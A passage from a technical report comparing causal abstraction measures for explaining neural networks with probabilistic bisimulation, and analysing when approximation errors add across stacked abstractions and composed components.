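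With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues designed a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and their code confirms that it passes all of these tests.

Interchange interventions use only activations that some input actually produces, so the accuracy does not measure what happens at other settings of the same neurons. If the base and the source are always the same input, it is the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm. The accuracy also depends only on the output. In the running example, if researchers copy x from one run into another and compare y with the flawless model's prediction, the accuracy is 0.905, because y is wrong when exactly one stage flips. Runs where both stages flip count as successes even though x is wrong. Méloux and colleagues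 conclude that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee a causal abstraction.

Their alternative, the Causal Abstraction Error, can compare any set of high-level variables. It samples high-level interventions, low-level implementations and contexts, computes a dissimilarity for each combination, and aggregates the results. It also disturbs the low-level variables that the abstraction leaves out, to check whether they are irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Only causal metrics that included this check reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. The Causal Abstraction Error passed every test and could converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, the systems were idealised and their abstraction maps were made by hand, which is an easier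 setting than a large trained network.

The table gives values for the two noisy stages. An experimenter can set the variables a and b, and the metric counts wrong bits.

| Measure | What is compared | Distance | Worst case or average | Two noisy stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, basic version | High-level states | Chosen metric | Worst context and intervention | 2 |
| With probabilities over contexts | High-level states | Chosen metric | Average over contexts, worst intervention | 0.145 |
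| With a threshold β | High-level states | Whether the error is at least β | Probability over contexts, worst intervention | 0.0975 for β = 1 |
| With a distribution over implementations | High-level states | Chosen metric | Average over contexts and implementations, worst high-level intervention | 0.145 |
| Rischel and Weichwald | Distributions over all high-level variables | Jensen-Shannon | Worst high-level intervention | 0.225 |
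| Zennaro and colleagues, all four measures | Distributions over chosen variables at either level | Jensen-Shannon | Worst case over the assessment set | 0.225 (complete set), 0.160 (parental set) |
| Approximate transformation (Geiger and colleagues) | High-level states | Any comparison function | Any statistic | Depends on the choices |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Outputs only | Match or mismatch | Average over swaps | 0.905 (1 is perfect) |
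| Causal Abstraction Error (Méloux and colleagues) | Chosen high-level variables, also after disturbing the leftovers | Chosen dissimilarity | Chosen aggregate over samples | Depends on the choices |

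## Can a causal abstraction be read as a bisimulation?

A causal abstraction's commuting square compares whole models, so its two routes need to agree only after every variable has settled. A bisimulation compares two systems one step at a time. For a layered model, the two tests are equivalent if experimenters can carry out every high-level intervention in every possible way. With fewer interventions, a model can pass the whole-model test but fail the step-by-step one.

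No published paper seems to spell out this translation. The two proofs, the examples with wires, flags and coins, and the judgements about which differences are deep are original to this report.

### Layers as moves

Take a low-level model with n layers, each of which reads only the layer before it. To keep the notation short, let the high-level model have one variable per layer, with the whole layer as its cluster. A low-level state is a pair (k, a), where k is the layer reached and a is the list of its activations. Two kinds of move lead to layer k + 1:

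- "Run on" draws the next activations from the layer's kernel, L(a).
- "Set to b" ignores a and writes the activations b.

The high-level model works the same way, with states (k, y) and kernels H(y). An observer sees the layer and the high-level value, so the label of the low-level state (k, a) is k together with τ(a). Moves in the two models also need matching names, so the low-level move "set to b" is named "set to τ(b)". Many low-level moves can share a name if they implement the same high-level intervention.

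The candidate bisimulation relates (k, a) to (k, τ(a)) and to no other high-level state. It groups whole activation patterns, whereas Prabhakar's version groups neurons. If connections skip layers, the state must also include any earlier activations that later layers use.

### If every step matches, the square commutes

The steps match if, for every layer and every activation pattern a,

τ(L(a)) = H(τ(a))

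where τ(L(a)) is the distribution that results from drawing activations from L(a) and applying τ to them.

In that case the relation is a bisimulation. Related states have the same label by construction. After a "set" move, b and τ(b) are related by definition, and every high-level setting has an implementation because τ reaches every high-level value. For "run on", drawing b from L(a) and pairing it with τ(b) gives a coupling that puts all its probability on related pairs. Its high-level states have distribution τ(L(a)), which equals H(τ(a)). No other coupling puts all its probability on related pairs, because each low-level state has only one high-level partner, so the relation is a bisimulation only if the steps match.

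The condition covers every activation pattern, including those that no input produces. Consider again the stage that stores x on three wires, with an abstraction map that takes the majority. These are the four patterns that map to x = 1:

| Wires | y if stage 2 takes the majority | y if stage 2 copies the first wire |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

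When stage 2 takes the majority, all four patterns lead to the same y, and the steps match. When it copies the first wire, the last pattern leads to a different y from the others, so no high-level rule that depends only on x can be right for all four.

Matching steps also make the whole square commute. If the abstracted low-level values have the right distribution up to layer k, one more matching step extends this to layer k + 1, whether the experimenter sets that layer or lets it run. After the last layer, the two models agree on every high-level variable. They agree even if the experimenter decides what to set next after seeing the high-level values so far, which is more than the definition of a causal abstraction requires.

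*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) discusses an example where the steps match. Two advertisements influence 99 voters, and a petition passes if more than 49 of them vote yes. The high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters and whether the petition passes. There are 2⁹⁹ possible voting patterns, which τ reduces to 34³ = 39,304 combinations of group totals. Patterns with the same totals always give the same outcome for the petition.

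With real-valued activations, the condition restricts the weights. Suppose two neurons hold u and v, τ keeps only their sum, and a neuron in the next layer computes αu + βv. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum, so the step can match only if α = β.

### If the square always commutes, every step matches

Now suppose the abstraction is exact for every high-level intervention and every low-level implementation of it. If we set any layer k to any activation pattern a, earlier layers no longer matter. In the low-level model, the next layer has the distribution L(a), which abstracts to τ(L(a)). In the high-level model, the same intervention sets the variable for layer k to τ(a), so the next variable has the distribution H(τ(a)). Exactness makes τ(L(a)) and H(τ(a)) equal. This holds for every k and a, so every step matches.

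In a model without layers, the experimenter isolates a variable's mechanism in the same way, by setting all of the variable's parents. The constructive abstractions of Beckers and colleagues allow enough interventions for this because they include every low-level intervention that has a high-level translation. *Abstracting Causal Models* calls the constructive notion the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use, but expects weaker notions, which this argument does not cover, to suit some applications better.

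This reading extends to approximate abstractions. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two routes, over all interventions and implementations. Isolating a layer shows that no single step is off by more than α, so the relation given by τ is an α-bisimulation. For the two noisy stages, α is 0.0975 and the largest step error is 0.05. Inferring the whole model's error from the step errors is harder because step errors can accumulate.

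Published results are consistent with this argument. For linear causal models, *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves that the models agree under interventions exactly when two local conditions hold. The order of the clusters must match that of the high-level variables, and the low-level weights between each pair of clusters must satisfy an equation involving the corresponding high-level coefficient. For general models, Lorenz and Tull note that any constructive abstraction implies a condition close to a step-by-step match on each high-level mechanism. Exact correspondence also requires that every influence on a variable's cluster pass through its parents' clusters, which is always true in the layered model above.

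### How the second argument can fail

The second argument works only if the experimenter can write any pattern into a layer. If the allowed interventions always put the same bit on all three wires, the version that copies the first wire passes every test, although its steps do not match. Restricting the relation to the patterns 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 repairs the translation. This smaller relation is a bisimulation for the remaining moves, because neither stage 1 nor the experimenter produces any other pattern. Narrowing the allowed interventions therefore reduces the number of states that the relation has to cover.

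Lorenz and Tull define an interchange abstraction similarly, but require agreement only for settings that the low-level model produces on some input, though different clusters may take their values from different inputs. This is closer to what researchers can test on a neural network.

Averaging causes a failure that restricting the set of states cannot fix. Suppose stage 1 computes x correctly and also writes a flag that is 1 with probability 0.05. Stage 2 copies x if the flag is 0 and flips it if the flag is 1. The high-level model has no flag, and its stage 2 flips x with probability 0.05. An intervention kernel sets x to the chosen value and draws the flag from its usual distribution.

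Rischel and Weichwald's error is 0 here, since the two models give the same distribution over x and y under every intervention. But the steps do not match, because the low-level stage never flips x when the flag is 0 and always flips x when the flag is 1. Neither case matches a flip probability of 0.05, and ordinary runs reach both states. The undiscounted bisimilarity distance between the starting states is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, although no observer of x and y could tell the models apart. Bian and Abate's example, where one system makes its random choice a step earlier, has the same structure.

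A result by Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, explains why averaging works. They consider a chain in which A influences B and B influences C, and ask when merging values of B still leaves a valid chain. Unless the two mechanisms happen to be tuned to each other, either the merged values must all have the same effect on C, or the distribution within each merged group must not depend on A.

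Matching steps give the same-effect case, but the flag falls under the other case because its probability is 0.05 whatever the inputs are. Englberger and Dhami give the example of voters with different initial leanings, who can share a group as long as the advertisements affect only the group's total and not its makeup. This kind of abstraction is safe only while nobody changes the distribution inside the group, and an experimenter who sets the flag to 1 does change it and gets the wrong y every time.

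### A condition on mechanisms

Both of these papers state their definitions in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Lorenz and Tull describe a model as assigning a set of values to each variable and a kernel to each mechanism. The model can also be used to answer queries, such as "set these variables and read those". An abstraction consists of maps τ for the variables such that, for every query, computing the answer in the low-level model and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ first and then computing the answer in the high-level model. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation.

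Most papers translate particular interventions upward, from the low level to the high level. Lorenz and Tull argue that translating queries downward is more natural. A high-level query such as "set x", with the value left open, corresponds to the low-level query "set the cluster for x". They prove that when the queries are interventions of this kind, the abstractions that result from this translation are the constructive ones.

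Their mechanism-level abstraction is stronger. It maps each high-level mechanism to a network of low-level mechanisms and requires the square to commute for each mechanism separately. This is the step-by-step match applied to one variable at a time instead of one layer. Because a single high-level mechanism can correspond to a network of low-level ones, the two models need not take the same number of steps. Like the matching condition for layers, the definition does not need interventions.

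Lorenz and Tull give an exact criterion for when a constructive abstraction is of this kind. For each high-level variable X, the criterion uses a collection containing X's cluster and all low-level variables that can influence that cluster by some path that avoids the clusters of X's parents. In a deterministic model, the collection must not contain anything from another high-level variable's cluster. In a probabilistic model, the collections for different high-level variables must not overlap.

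The stricter rule matters when a low-level variable Z belongs to no cluster but feeds into both X and Y. The mechanism for each must then compute its own copy of Z. The two copies always agree if Z is deterministic, but if Z is random they may differ, and X and Y lose a correlation they had in the low-level model.

Another of their examples is a constructive abstraction that fails the criterion. In it, a high-level variable has no parents, even though a variable outside its low-level cluster feeds into that cluster. The abstraction can be exact only because τ removes that influence. This pair would still count as bisimilar, since bisimulation requires the next high-level value to have the right distribution and does not compare arrows. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires the causal graphs to correspond.

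Englberger and Dhami earlier defined abstraction with one commuting square per mechanism and stated that this is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions. According to Lorenz and Tull, that definition needs a correction and is then the same as the mechanism-level one. They leave open how many practical abstractions meet the stronger condition. They also leave approximate versions to future work, so this link between the two fields currently covers only exact agreement.

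### Locally consistent abstractions

Erik Jenner reached a similar condition while studying neural networks. His *Research agenda formalizing abstractions of computations* defines a computation as a set of memory states with a function that performs one step. An abstraction is a function on memory states with its own step function, where stepping and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then stepping. For a deterministic system, this is the relation that τ defines above, without the "set" moves.

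An abstraction that keeps every detail also passes this test, as does one that sends all states to a single point, but neither is useful. Jenner therefore wants an abstraction that keeps some chosen information about the output and is otherwise as coarse as possible. He listed as an open problem whether a unique coarsest one always exists, and later added that it does. The same result holds in bisimulation theory for a finite system. If the labels carry the information to be kept, merging all bisimilar states gives the unique coarsest abstraction.

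Locally consistent abstractions apply Jenner's idea to a graph of variables. Write f for a low-level variable's function and g for its high-level counterpart. The condition for every variable is

g(τ(parents)) = τ(f(parents))

Researchers seldom know τ for the inside of a network, so they can train a map for each variable and accept the high-level model if some choice of maps works. The output map has to stay fixed, because a map that sends every output to the same value would make almost any explanation pass.

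If the condition held for every possible activation, the whole square would commute, by the first argument above. In practice researchers can check it only on samples, usually activations from ordinary inputs, so some incomplete explanations pass. Suppose a network computes the same number twice and outputs the average of the two copies. An explanation that mentions only one copy predicts every ordinary output correctly. But if an experimenter changes that copy from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0, the explanation predicts an output of 1, while the network outputs ½.

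Interchange intervention accuracy would detect this error if the tests included that swap. But if a network's output never changes, any high-level model with the same constant output scores perfectly, whatever its internal steps. Locally consistent abstraction can reject such a model because it requires each of the model's steps to have a counterpart in the network.

### Which differences are deep?

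An abstraction map is a function, whereas a bisimulation may be any relation, but this difference matters little in the exact case. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) uses a standard definition of bisimulation as an equivalence relation on the states of a decision process, and every equivalence relation yields a function that sends each state to its class. Two processes are bisimilar if they become the same process when the equivalent states within each are merged. So two networks that implement the same algorithm are bisimilar, even if neither is an abstraction of the other.

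The difference matters more for approximate agreement, because ε-bisimilar states do not form equivalence classes. In the flag example, τ relates every low-level state to a high-level one, including the state whose flag is 1. That pair differs by 0.95 at the next step, so ε has to be 0.95. A relation that leaves this state out needs an ε of only 0.05, to cover the probability of reaching it. A worst-case error defined through τ can therefore be much larger than the best ε for the same two models.

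The two approaches also differ, more superficially, in where the metric comes from. Beckers and colleagues ask the modeller for a metric on high-level states, whereas the bisimilarity distance is derived from the labels and the system's own behaviour. But a modeller can compute the bisimilarity distance on the high-level model and use that. If only y has a visible label, a wrong x then counts as an error of 1 when stage 2 copies x and 0 when stage 2 ignores it. The modeller still has to choose the labels. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) involves a similar choice, since it merges states that are equivalent as explanations of a chosen property.

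Causal models compare settled states, while bisimulations compare runs. This difference also matters little as long as influence flows in one direction, because each variable receives its value once and the settled state records the whole run. With feedback, a system may settle only in the limit or not at all, but a bisimulation can still compare its steps. The causal definitions of Beckers and colleagues and of Lorenz and Tull exclude feedback.

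The deepest difference is when random choices happen. A structural causal model fixes all its background values before anyone intervenes, whereas a chain of kernels makes each layer's random choices when it reaches that layer. Suppose an experimenter sets a bit x. One model tosses a fair coin and outputs x on heads and 1 − x on tails. Another model ignores x and outputs 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The two are identical as kernels, because the output is a fair coin toss whatever x is. But if the coin is tossed before the experimenter sets x, changing x would have changed the output in the first model and not in the second.

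No translation of contexts can make these two models agree, because the same translation would have to work for both settings of x. The models are also not bisimilar if the state includes the result of the toss from the start, but they are bisimilar if the toss comes after x is set. Lorenz and Tull treat such cases with a separate notion, counterfactual abstraction, in which a query involves running several copies of a model on the same background values, with different interventions on each copy.

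The flag example depends on timing too. If stage 2 draws the flag itself, the state after stage 1 contains only x, every step matches, and the bisimilarity distance falls from 0.095 to 0. Under Lorenz and Tull's criterion, this change is allowed when the flag belongs to no cluster and affects nothing except y. Random values can be drawn late for claims about how often each outcome follows an intervention, but must be fixed at the start for claims about what would have happened in a particular run. This distinction disappears if both models are deterministic once the input is given, as most neural networks and the algorithms proposed for them are.

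## Do errors add when one abstraction is built on another?

A modeller who simplifies a detailed model M into M′, and later simplifies M′ into M″, usually measures the error of each step, but ultimately needs to know how far M″ is from M. Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017 that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, and Beckers and Halpern proved the same for a stricter notion of abstraction. When the steps are inexact, whether their errors add depends on how error is measured.

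### Distances and relations that chain

Pseudometrics obey the triangle inequality, so errors measured with them add. This is true of total variation distance and the bisimilarity distance, provided all comparisons use the same labels and the same discount.

An ε-bisimulation is a relation, not a distance, but its tolerances add too. Suppose R₁ relates s to t with tolerance ε₁, and R₂ relates t to u with tolerance ε₂. For every set A of states,

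τ(s)(A) ≤ τ(t)(R₁(A)) + ε₁ ≤ τ(u)(R₂(R₁(A))) + ε₁ + ε₂

The first inequality is the condition on R₁, and the second is the condition on R₂ applied to the set R₁(A). So the composed relation, which links two states whenever R₁ and R₂ connect them through a third, has tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. Approximate simulations compose for the same reason, if both run in the same direction. Their output tolerances add, and for noisy systems their probability tolerances add too.

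The sum of the tolerances can equal the true difference. Spork and colleagues show this with a row of states similar to t₀ to t₂₀, the 21 states that showed the problem with the weaker definition of ε-bisimulation. Each state in their row is 0.05-bisimilar to the next, and the twenty tolerances add up to 1, the exact distance between the two ends.

### Merging states can break the chain

To build a smaller chain, a verification tool has to sort states into groups and merge each group. This requires an equivalence relation, which an ε-bisimulation need not be. Spork and colleagues therefore also study ε-perturbed bisimilarity. Two chains are ε-perturbed bisimilar if they can be made exactly bisimilar by changing each state's transition probabilities by at most ε/2 in total variation. Spork and colleagues prove that these tolerances do not add. If one chain is ε₁-perturbed bisimilar to a second,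 and the second is ε₂-perturbed bisimilar to a third, the first and third need not be (ε₁ + ε₂)-perturbed bisimilar.

Three chains that toss coins show why. Each chain makes one hidden move and then tosses a coin:

- Chain S moves to one of two states with probability ½ each, and both states toss a fair coin.
- Chain T also moves to one of two states with probability ½ each. One has a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and the other has a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4.
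- Chain Q always moves to the same state, which tosses a fair coin.

S and Q are exactly bisimilar, since Q is S with its two identical states merged. S and T are 0.1-perturbed bisimilar, because this tolerance allows each coin to change by 0.05, and changing the coins in both chains to 0.55 and 0.45 makes the chains bisimilar. If tolerances added, Q and T would also be 0.1-perturbed bisimilar. But Q has only one coin, which can match both of T's coins only if they become equal, and that requires each to change by 0.1. The smallest possible ε for Q and T is therefore 0.2, although the tolerances for the two steps are 0 and 0.1.

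Ordinary ε-bisimulation avoids the problem because it can relate the fair coin to both of T's coins without relating those coins to each other. Q and T are 0.1-bisimilar.

Spork and colleagues find the same division among all eight notions they compare. Only the notions that require an equivalence relation, including branching ε-bisimulation, suit merging, and errors add only under the others, including weak ε-bisimulation. The gap between the two groups can be large. For any positive ε up to ¼, however small, some pairs of chains are ε-bisimilar but not ¼-perturbed bisimilar.

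A modeller who merges states in several stages can still bound the total error by adding the tolerances. Any two ε-perturbed bisimilar chains are also ε-bisimilar, so the last chain is ε-bisimilar to the first when ε is the sum of the tolerances, and the bounds on behaviour that follow from ε-bisimilarity apply. The modeller loses only the guarantee that small changes would make the first and last chains behave identically.

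### Two air conditioners and a thermometer

Some common measures of error between causal models do not add at all. Rischel and Weichwald demonstrate this with their model of a room, in which the air conditioners have settings A₁ and A₂ and the thermometer shows T. All three variables take whole-number values from 1 to 100. The settings are independent, and every setting is equally likely. The probability that T = n is proportional to

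- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if A₁ is at 100 and A₂ is not,
- 1/100ⁿ if A₁ is not at 100.

The first simplification, M′, removes A₂'s influence on the temperature. For A₁ = 100, it predicts the average over A₂, which weights the 1/n³ distribution by 0.99 and the 1/n² distribution by 0.01. The second simplification, M″, also removes A₁'s influence and always predicts the overall average.

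Suppose an experimenter sets both air conditioners to 100. A temperature above 1 then has probability 39% in M, 17% in M′ and 1.2% in M″. (The paper prints 0.01% for M″, but its formulas give 1.2%.)

Rischel and Weichwald first measure the error of each step with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the more detailed model's prediction and Q is the simpler one's. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the outcome is under P than under Q. The step from M to M′ costs 0.22, and the step from M′ to M″ costs 0.39. Going straight from M to M″ costs 1.52, about two and a half times the sum.

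The excess comes from the averaging. For any single temperature, the logarithms for the two steps add up to the logarithm for the whole simplification. But the second step's error averages its logarithms over the outcomes M′ predicts, whereas the total error averages over the outcomes M predicts. M gives temperatures above 1 more than twice the probability that M′ does, and M″ nearly rules them out. Averaged over M's outcomes, the second step's logarithms come to 1.30 instead of 0.39, so the total is 0.22 + 1.30 = 1.52.

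| Measure | M to M′ | M′ to M″ | Sum of steps | M to M″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithms | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, in bits | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

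Rischel and Weichwald report Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.20 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 for the total, using natural logarithms. In either unit, the total is less than the sum of the steps. The Jensen-Shannon divergence fails the test, but only to a limited extent, because the square root of the total is at most the sum of the square roots of the steps. Two steps with a divergence of 0.01 each can have a total of at most 0.04.

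The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such limit. Take three distributions over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities proportional to 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2ˣ. The divergence of the first from the second is finite. The divergence of the second from the third is also finite, because the logarithm of the probability ratio grows in proportion to x and the sum of x/x³ is finite. But the divergence of the first from the third is infinite, because the logarithm again grows in proportion to x while the weights are now 1/x², and the sum of x/x² is infinite. Rischel and Weichwald mix such distributions and cut them off after finitely many outcomes to construct examples in which the divergence at each step is as small as desired and the total divergence is as large as desired. Scores that average this divergence over interventions have the same weakness, since the average may be over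 a single intervention.

### Why Jensen-Shannon errors add

Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error from M to M″ is at most e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is their error for the step from M to M′ and e₂ is the error for the step from M′ to M″. The proof needs only the triangle inequality and the fact that further processing never increases the distance between two distributions.

Any intervention on M″ leads to three distributions over M″'s variables:

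1. Run M″ with the intervention.
2. Translate the intervention down one level, run M′ and measure the result in M″'s variables.
3. Translate the intervention down two levels, run M and measure the result, first in M′'s variables and then in M″'s.

The distance between the first and second distributions is at most e₂, by the definition of e₂. If the distance between the second and third is at most e₁, then the distance between the first and third is at most e₁ + e₂ by the triangle inequality, which completes the proof.

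Just before the last measurement, the second and third distributions are both still over the variables of M′. For any one intervention on M′, they are at most e₁ apart by definition. This bound still holds if the translation from M″ chooses at random among several interventions on M′. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information a sample gives about which of the two distributions it came from. An observer who knows which intervention the translation chose gets, on average, no more of this information than the worst intervention allows, and an observer who doesn't know gets no more than that. The last measurement processes samples from both distributions in the same way, which cannot add information about their source, so the distance remains at most e₁.

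The argument works for any distance with these two properties, including total variation distance. Zennaro and colleagues use the same properties to prove that errors add for each of their four measures. The proofs differ slightly because the paths around the square run in different directions.

Their inequality applies to particular pairs of variable groups. When some variables of M″ are set and others are read, the composite error is at most the sum of the two steps' errors on the corresponding variables. The overall errors are therefore guaranteed to obey the same bound only if the first step's assessment set includes those corresponding pairs, and a small set may omit them. In the running example, let M be the two noisy stages, M′ the flawless stages and M″ a model that drops x and computes y directly from a and b. With the parental assessment set, the first step's error is 0.160 and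 the step from M′ to M″ is exact. But the composite predicts y from a and b, and its error is 0.222, more than 0.160 + 0. With the complete assessment set, the first step's error is 0.225, so the bound holds.

The composite error of 0.222 is also slightly smaller than 0.225, because dropping x hides the runs in which both stages flip. Zennaro and colleagues give a more extreme case, where M′ has the wrong mechanism and M″ restores the original one, so the first step has a positive error and the composite has none. The sum of the errors is only an upper limit, so the final model can be accurate even if an intermediate model is poor.

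Additivity also lets a modeller reuse experiments. Rischel and Weichwald argue informally that reality can take the place of the most detailed model. If experiments show that M is within 0.1 of reality, and M′ is within 0.05 of M, then M′ is within 0.15 of reality, and no new experiments are needed. This requires people to carry out each intervention of M′ by drawing one of the corresponding interventions of M and performing it.

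### The stretch factor

Beckers and colleagues measure errors with a metric on states, and a coarse model's metric may be only weakly related to a detailed model's. They examine the case where one of the two steps is exact and the other is an approximation that keeps the same variables.

Suppose M_H is an exact abstraction of M_L, and we replace M_H with a model whose predictions are always within α of M_H's. Running M_L and applying τ to the result gives exactly M_H's prediction, so the replacement's error as an abstraction of M_L is at most α.

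In the opposite order, the approximation comes first. Beckers and colleagues use the ideal gas law as an illustration. A physicist first pretends that the particles collide without friction, and then replaces their kinetic energy with a temperature. Let M′_L be an approximation of M_L that is always within α, and let M_H be an exact abstraction of M′_L. The error of M_H as an abstraction of M_L is then at most kα, where

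k = max over u and i of d_H(τ(M_L(u, i)), τ(M′_L(u, i))) / d_L(M_L(u, i), M′_L(u, i))

The maximum is over the contexts and interventions for which the two low-level states differ. The numerator is the distance between those states after abstraction, and the denominator is their distance before it, so k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies the approximation's errors.

The size of k depends on τ. Suppose the low-level state is a list of 100 sea temperatures, and d_L is the largest difference in any one of them. Then k is at most 1 if τ takes the average, but can be 100 if τ takes the sum. If τ instead reports 1 when the average is above some cut-off and 0 otherwise, an error of 0.01 degrees can put the average on the wrong side of the cut-off. That turns a distance of 0.01 into a distance of 1, so k is again 100, and it could be larger if the temperatures were recorded more finely.

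When both steps are inexact, the same reasoning gives a total error of at most

k · e₁ + e₂

where k is now the stretch factor of the second abstraction map, applied to the errors that the first step leaves. In a longer stack, every later map can stretch the first error again. If each level adds up pairs of readings, each map can double the largest difference, and after ten further levels an error of 0.01 can grow to 10.24. If each level averages the pairs instead, it stays at or below 0.01.

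Rischel and Weichwald point out that Kantorovich errors add under the same condition. If the maps between spaces are non-expansive, k is at most 1 and the bound becomes e₁ + e₂. In the proof for the Jensen-Shannon distance, only the last measurement needs this condition. Choosing among interventions at random causes no difficulty, because the Kantorovich distance between two averages is never larger than the largest distance between the distributions averaged. For two particular models, the condition is stricter than necessary, because k depends only on the states those models produce.

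Jensen-Shannon and total variation distances need no stretch factor because they ignore how far apart outcomes are. For the same reason, even a tiny difference between two deterministic predictions gets the maximum distance of 1 at the first step. A metric on outcomes reflects the size of the difference, so the modeller can check whether later steps magnify it.

### Can every approximate abstraction be split into two steps?

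Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction cannot always be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. When it can, a modeller can attribute part of the error to a wrong mechanism and treat the rest of the simplification as sound.

In the first counterexample, the low-level variables A, B and C are bits that are normally 0. The high-level variables D and E record whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. The allowed interventions set A or B, and none of them corresponds to setting D or E. The high-level model always predicts that D and E are 0. Setting B to 1 makes both of them 1, so the error is √2 in Euclidean distance. The high-level model would be exact only if the low-level equations were changed so that A, B and C always agree. Setting B would then have to change A, and setting A would have to change B, so each would be a cause of the other,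 which these causal models do not allow.

Changing the high-level model can fail in the same way. In the second counterexample, X₁ determines X₂, which determines X₃. One high-level variable stands for X₁ and X₃, and the other stands for X₂. Setting the first high-level variable changes X₂, and setting the second changes X₃, which is part of the first, so an exact high-level model would again need causation in both directions. This happens even though the abstraction map is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables.

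Beckers and colleagues prove that the other split always exists for constructive maps, because M_H is an exact abstraction of some low-level model with the same variables as M_L. An algorithm can find such a model in time polynomial in the number of allowed interventions times the number of contexts. The construction runs M_H and then picks, for each prediction, a low-level state that τ maps to that prediction.

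The theorem does not guarantee that this new model is close to M_L. If x is stored on three wires and τ takes the majority, the construction may represent x = 1 by 1, 1, 0 even though the real system always produces 1, 1, 1. The abstraction error can then be 0 while the two low-level models disagree on every run. So the split shows that a suitable intermediate model exists, but does not give a useful error for each step.

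### Averaged scores

A worst-case error accounts for every intervention that a later step might depend on, whereas an averaged score counts each one only in proportion to its weight in the test. Accordingly, Zennaro and colleagues claim the triangle inequality when the overall error is the largest individual error, but not for averages in general.

Suppose a researcher draws interventions i on M from a distribution P and finds that M′ makes the wrong prediction with probability p. Another test draws interventions j on M′ from a distribution Q and finds that M″ makes the wrong prediction with probability q. Let ω₁ translate interventions on M into interventions on M′. If M′ is right about i, and M″ is right about ω₁(i), then M″ is right about M under i. A failure of the composite therefore requires a failure in at least one of the steps:

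Pr(composite fails) ≤ p + Pr(second step fails on ω₁(i))

The last term equals q if ω₁(i) has distribution Q, that is, if the second test drew its interventions from the distribution that the first level produces. The combined failure rate is then at most p + q.

Without that condition, q barely constrains the composite's failure rate. Suppose the second test gives equal weight to 50 interventions, and M″ fails 2% of the time. It may always fail on one intervention and never on the other 49. If ω₁ sends every intervention on M to that one, the composite always fails, even if the failure rates of the two steps are 0 and 0.02.

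The model from Geiger and colleagues that rounds numbers down before adding them shows how this could happen. It is wrong for 45% of random pairs, but never for pairs of multiples of ten and always for pairs of numbers that end in 9. The average over random pairs would be a poor estimate of the error rate in either case.

The composite's failure rate is at most p + q + δ, where δ is the total variation distance between Q and the distribution of ω₁(i). This is weaker than a bound of p + q, but only slightly when the two distributions are close. In the example with 50 interventions, δ is 0.98, so the bound is 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. Another bound is p + cq, where c is the largest ratio of an intervention's probability under the distribution of ω₁(i) to its probability under Q. In the example c is 50, so this bound is also 1.

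Averaging over contexts does not cause this problem in the definition by Beckers and colleagues. They require the translation of contexts to map the low-level probabilities exactly onto the high-level ones, so the second abstraction's error is already averaged over the contexts that the first produces. They don't require this for interventions, and instead use the intervention with the largest error.

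Researchers can fix the problem with averaged scores by drawing interventions on M, translating them to M′, and testing M″ on the results. This usually takes little compute, since it requires running only the two simpler models. If an intervention kernel instead translates interventions downward from M″, the researcher has to test the step from M to M′ on the interventions that the kernel produces.

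## Do errors stay bounded from one layer to the next?

Errors can behave differently when a modeller connects components instead of stacking abstractions, because an error in one component's output becomes part of the next one's input. Suppose an engineer replaces every layer of a 24-layer network with a simpler layer that is within 0.01 of the original on every input. The network's output may be off by 0.09, by 0.24 or by more than 300, depending on how much the layers magnify or shrink differences in their inputs.

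### Which ways of combining systems are safe?

Verification researchers study this question with process calculi, small languages whose operators build complex systems from simple ones, for example by running one after the other or both at once. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, calculate how far apart two combined systems can be, given the bisimilarity distances between their parts. The processes in the paper perform visible actions instead of showing labels, so two processes are at distance 1 if one can immediately perform an action that the other cannot.

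Some operators are non-extensive, meaning the distance between two combined systems is at most the largest distance between corresponding parts. A choice between two processes, random or not, has this property, and so does an action followed by a random choice of what to do next. Only one of the alternatives runs, so differences in the others are never observed.

Running two processes in sequence or in parallel is not non-extensive, because both parts run and either may reveal a difference. These operators are still non-expansive, so the distance is at most the sum of the parts' distances. Without a discount, the exact bound for parts at distances d₁ and d₂ is

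d₁ + (1 − d₁) · d₂

because a difference in the second part adds something new only if the first part has not already shown one. With d₁ = d₂ = 0.05 this gives 0.0975, the distance between the two noisy stages and their flawless model.

A discount lowers the bound further when one part must wait for the other. The table is for two parts that each fail with probability 0.05 after their first step. Without a discount, each part is at distance 0.05 from a flawless one. With λ = 0.9, the distance is 0.045.

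| How the parts combine | No discount | λ = 0.9 |
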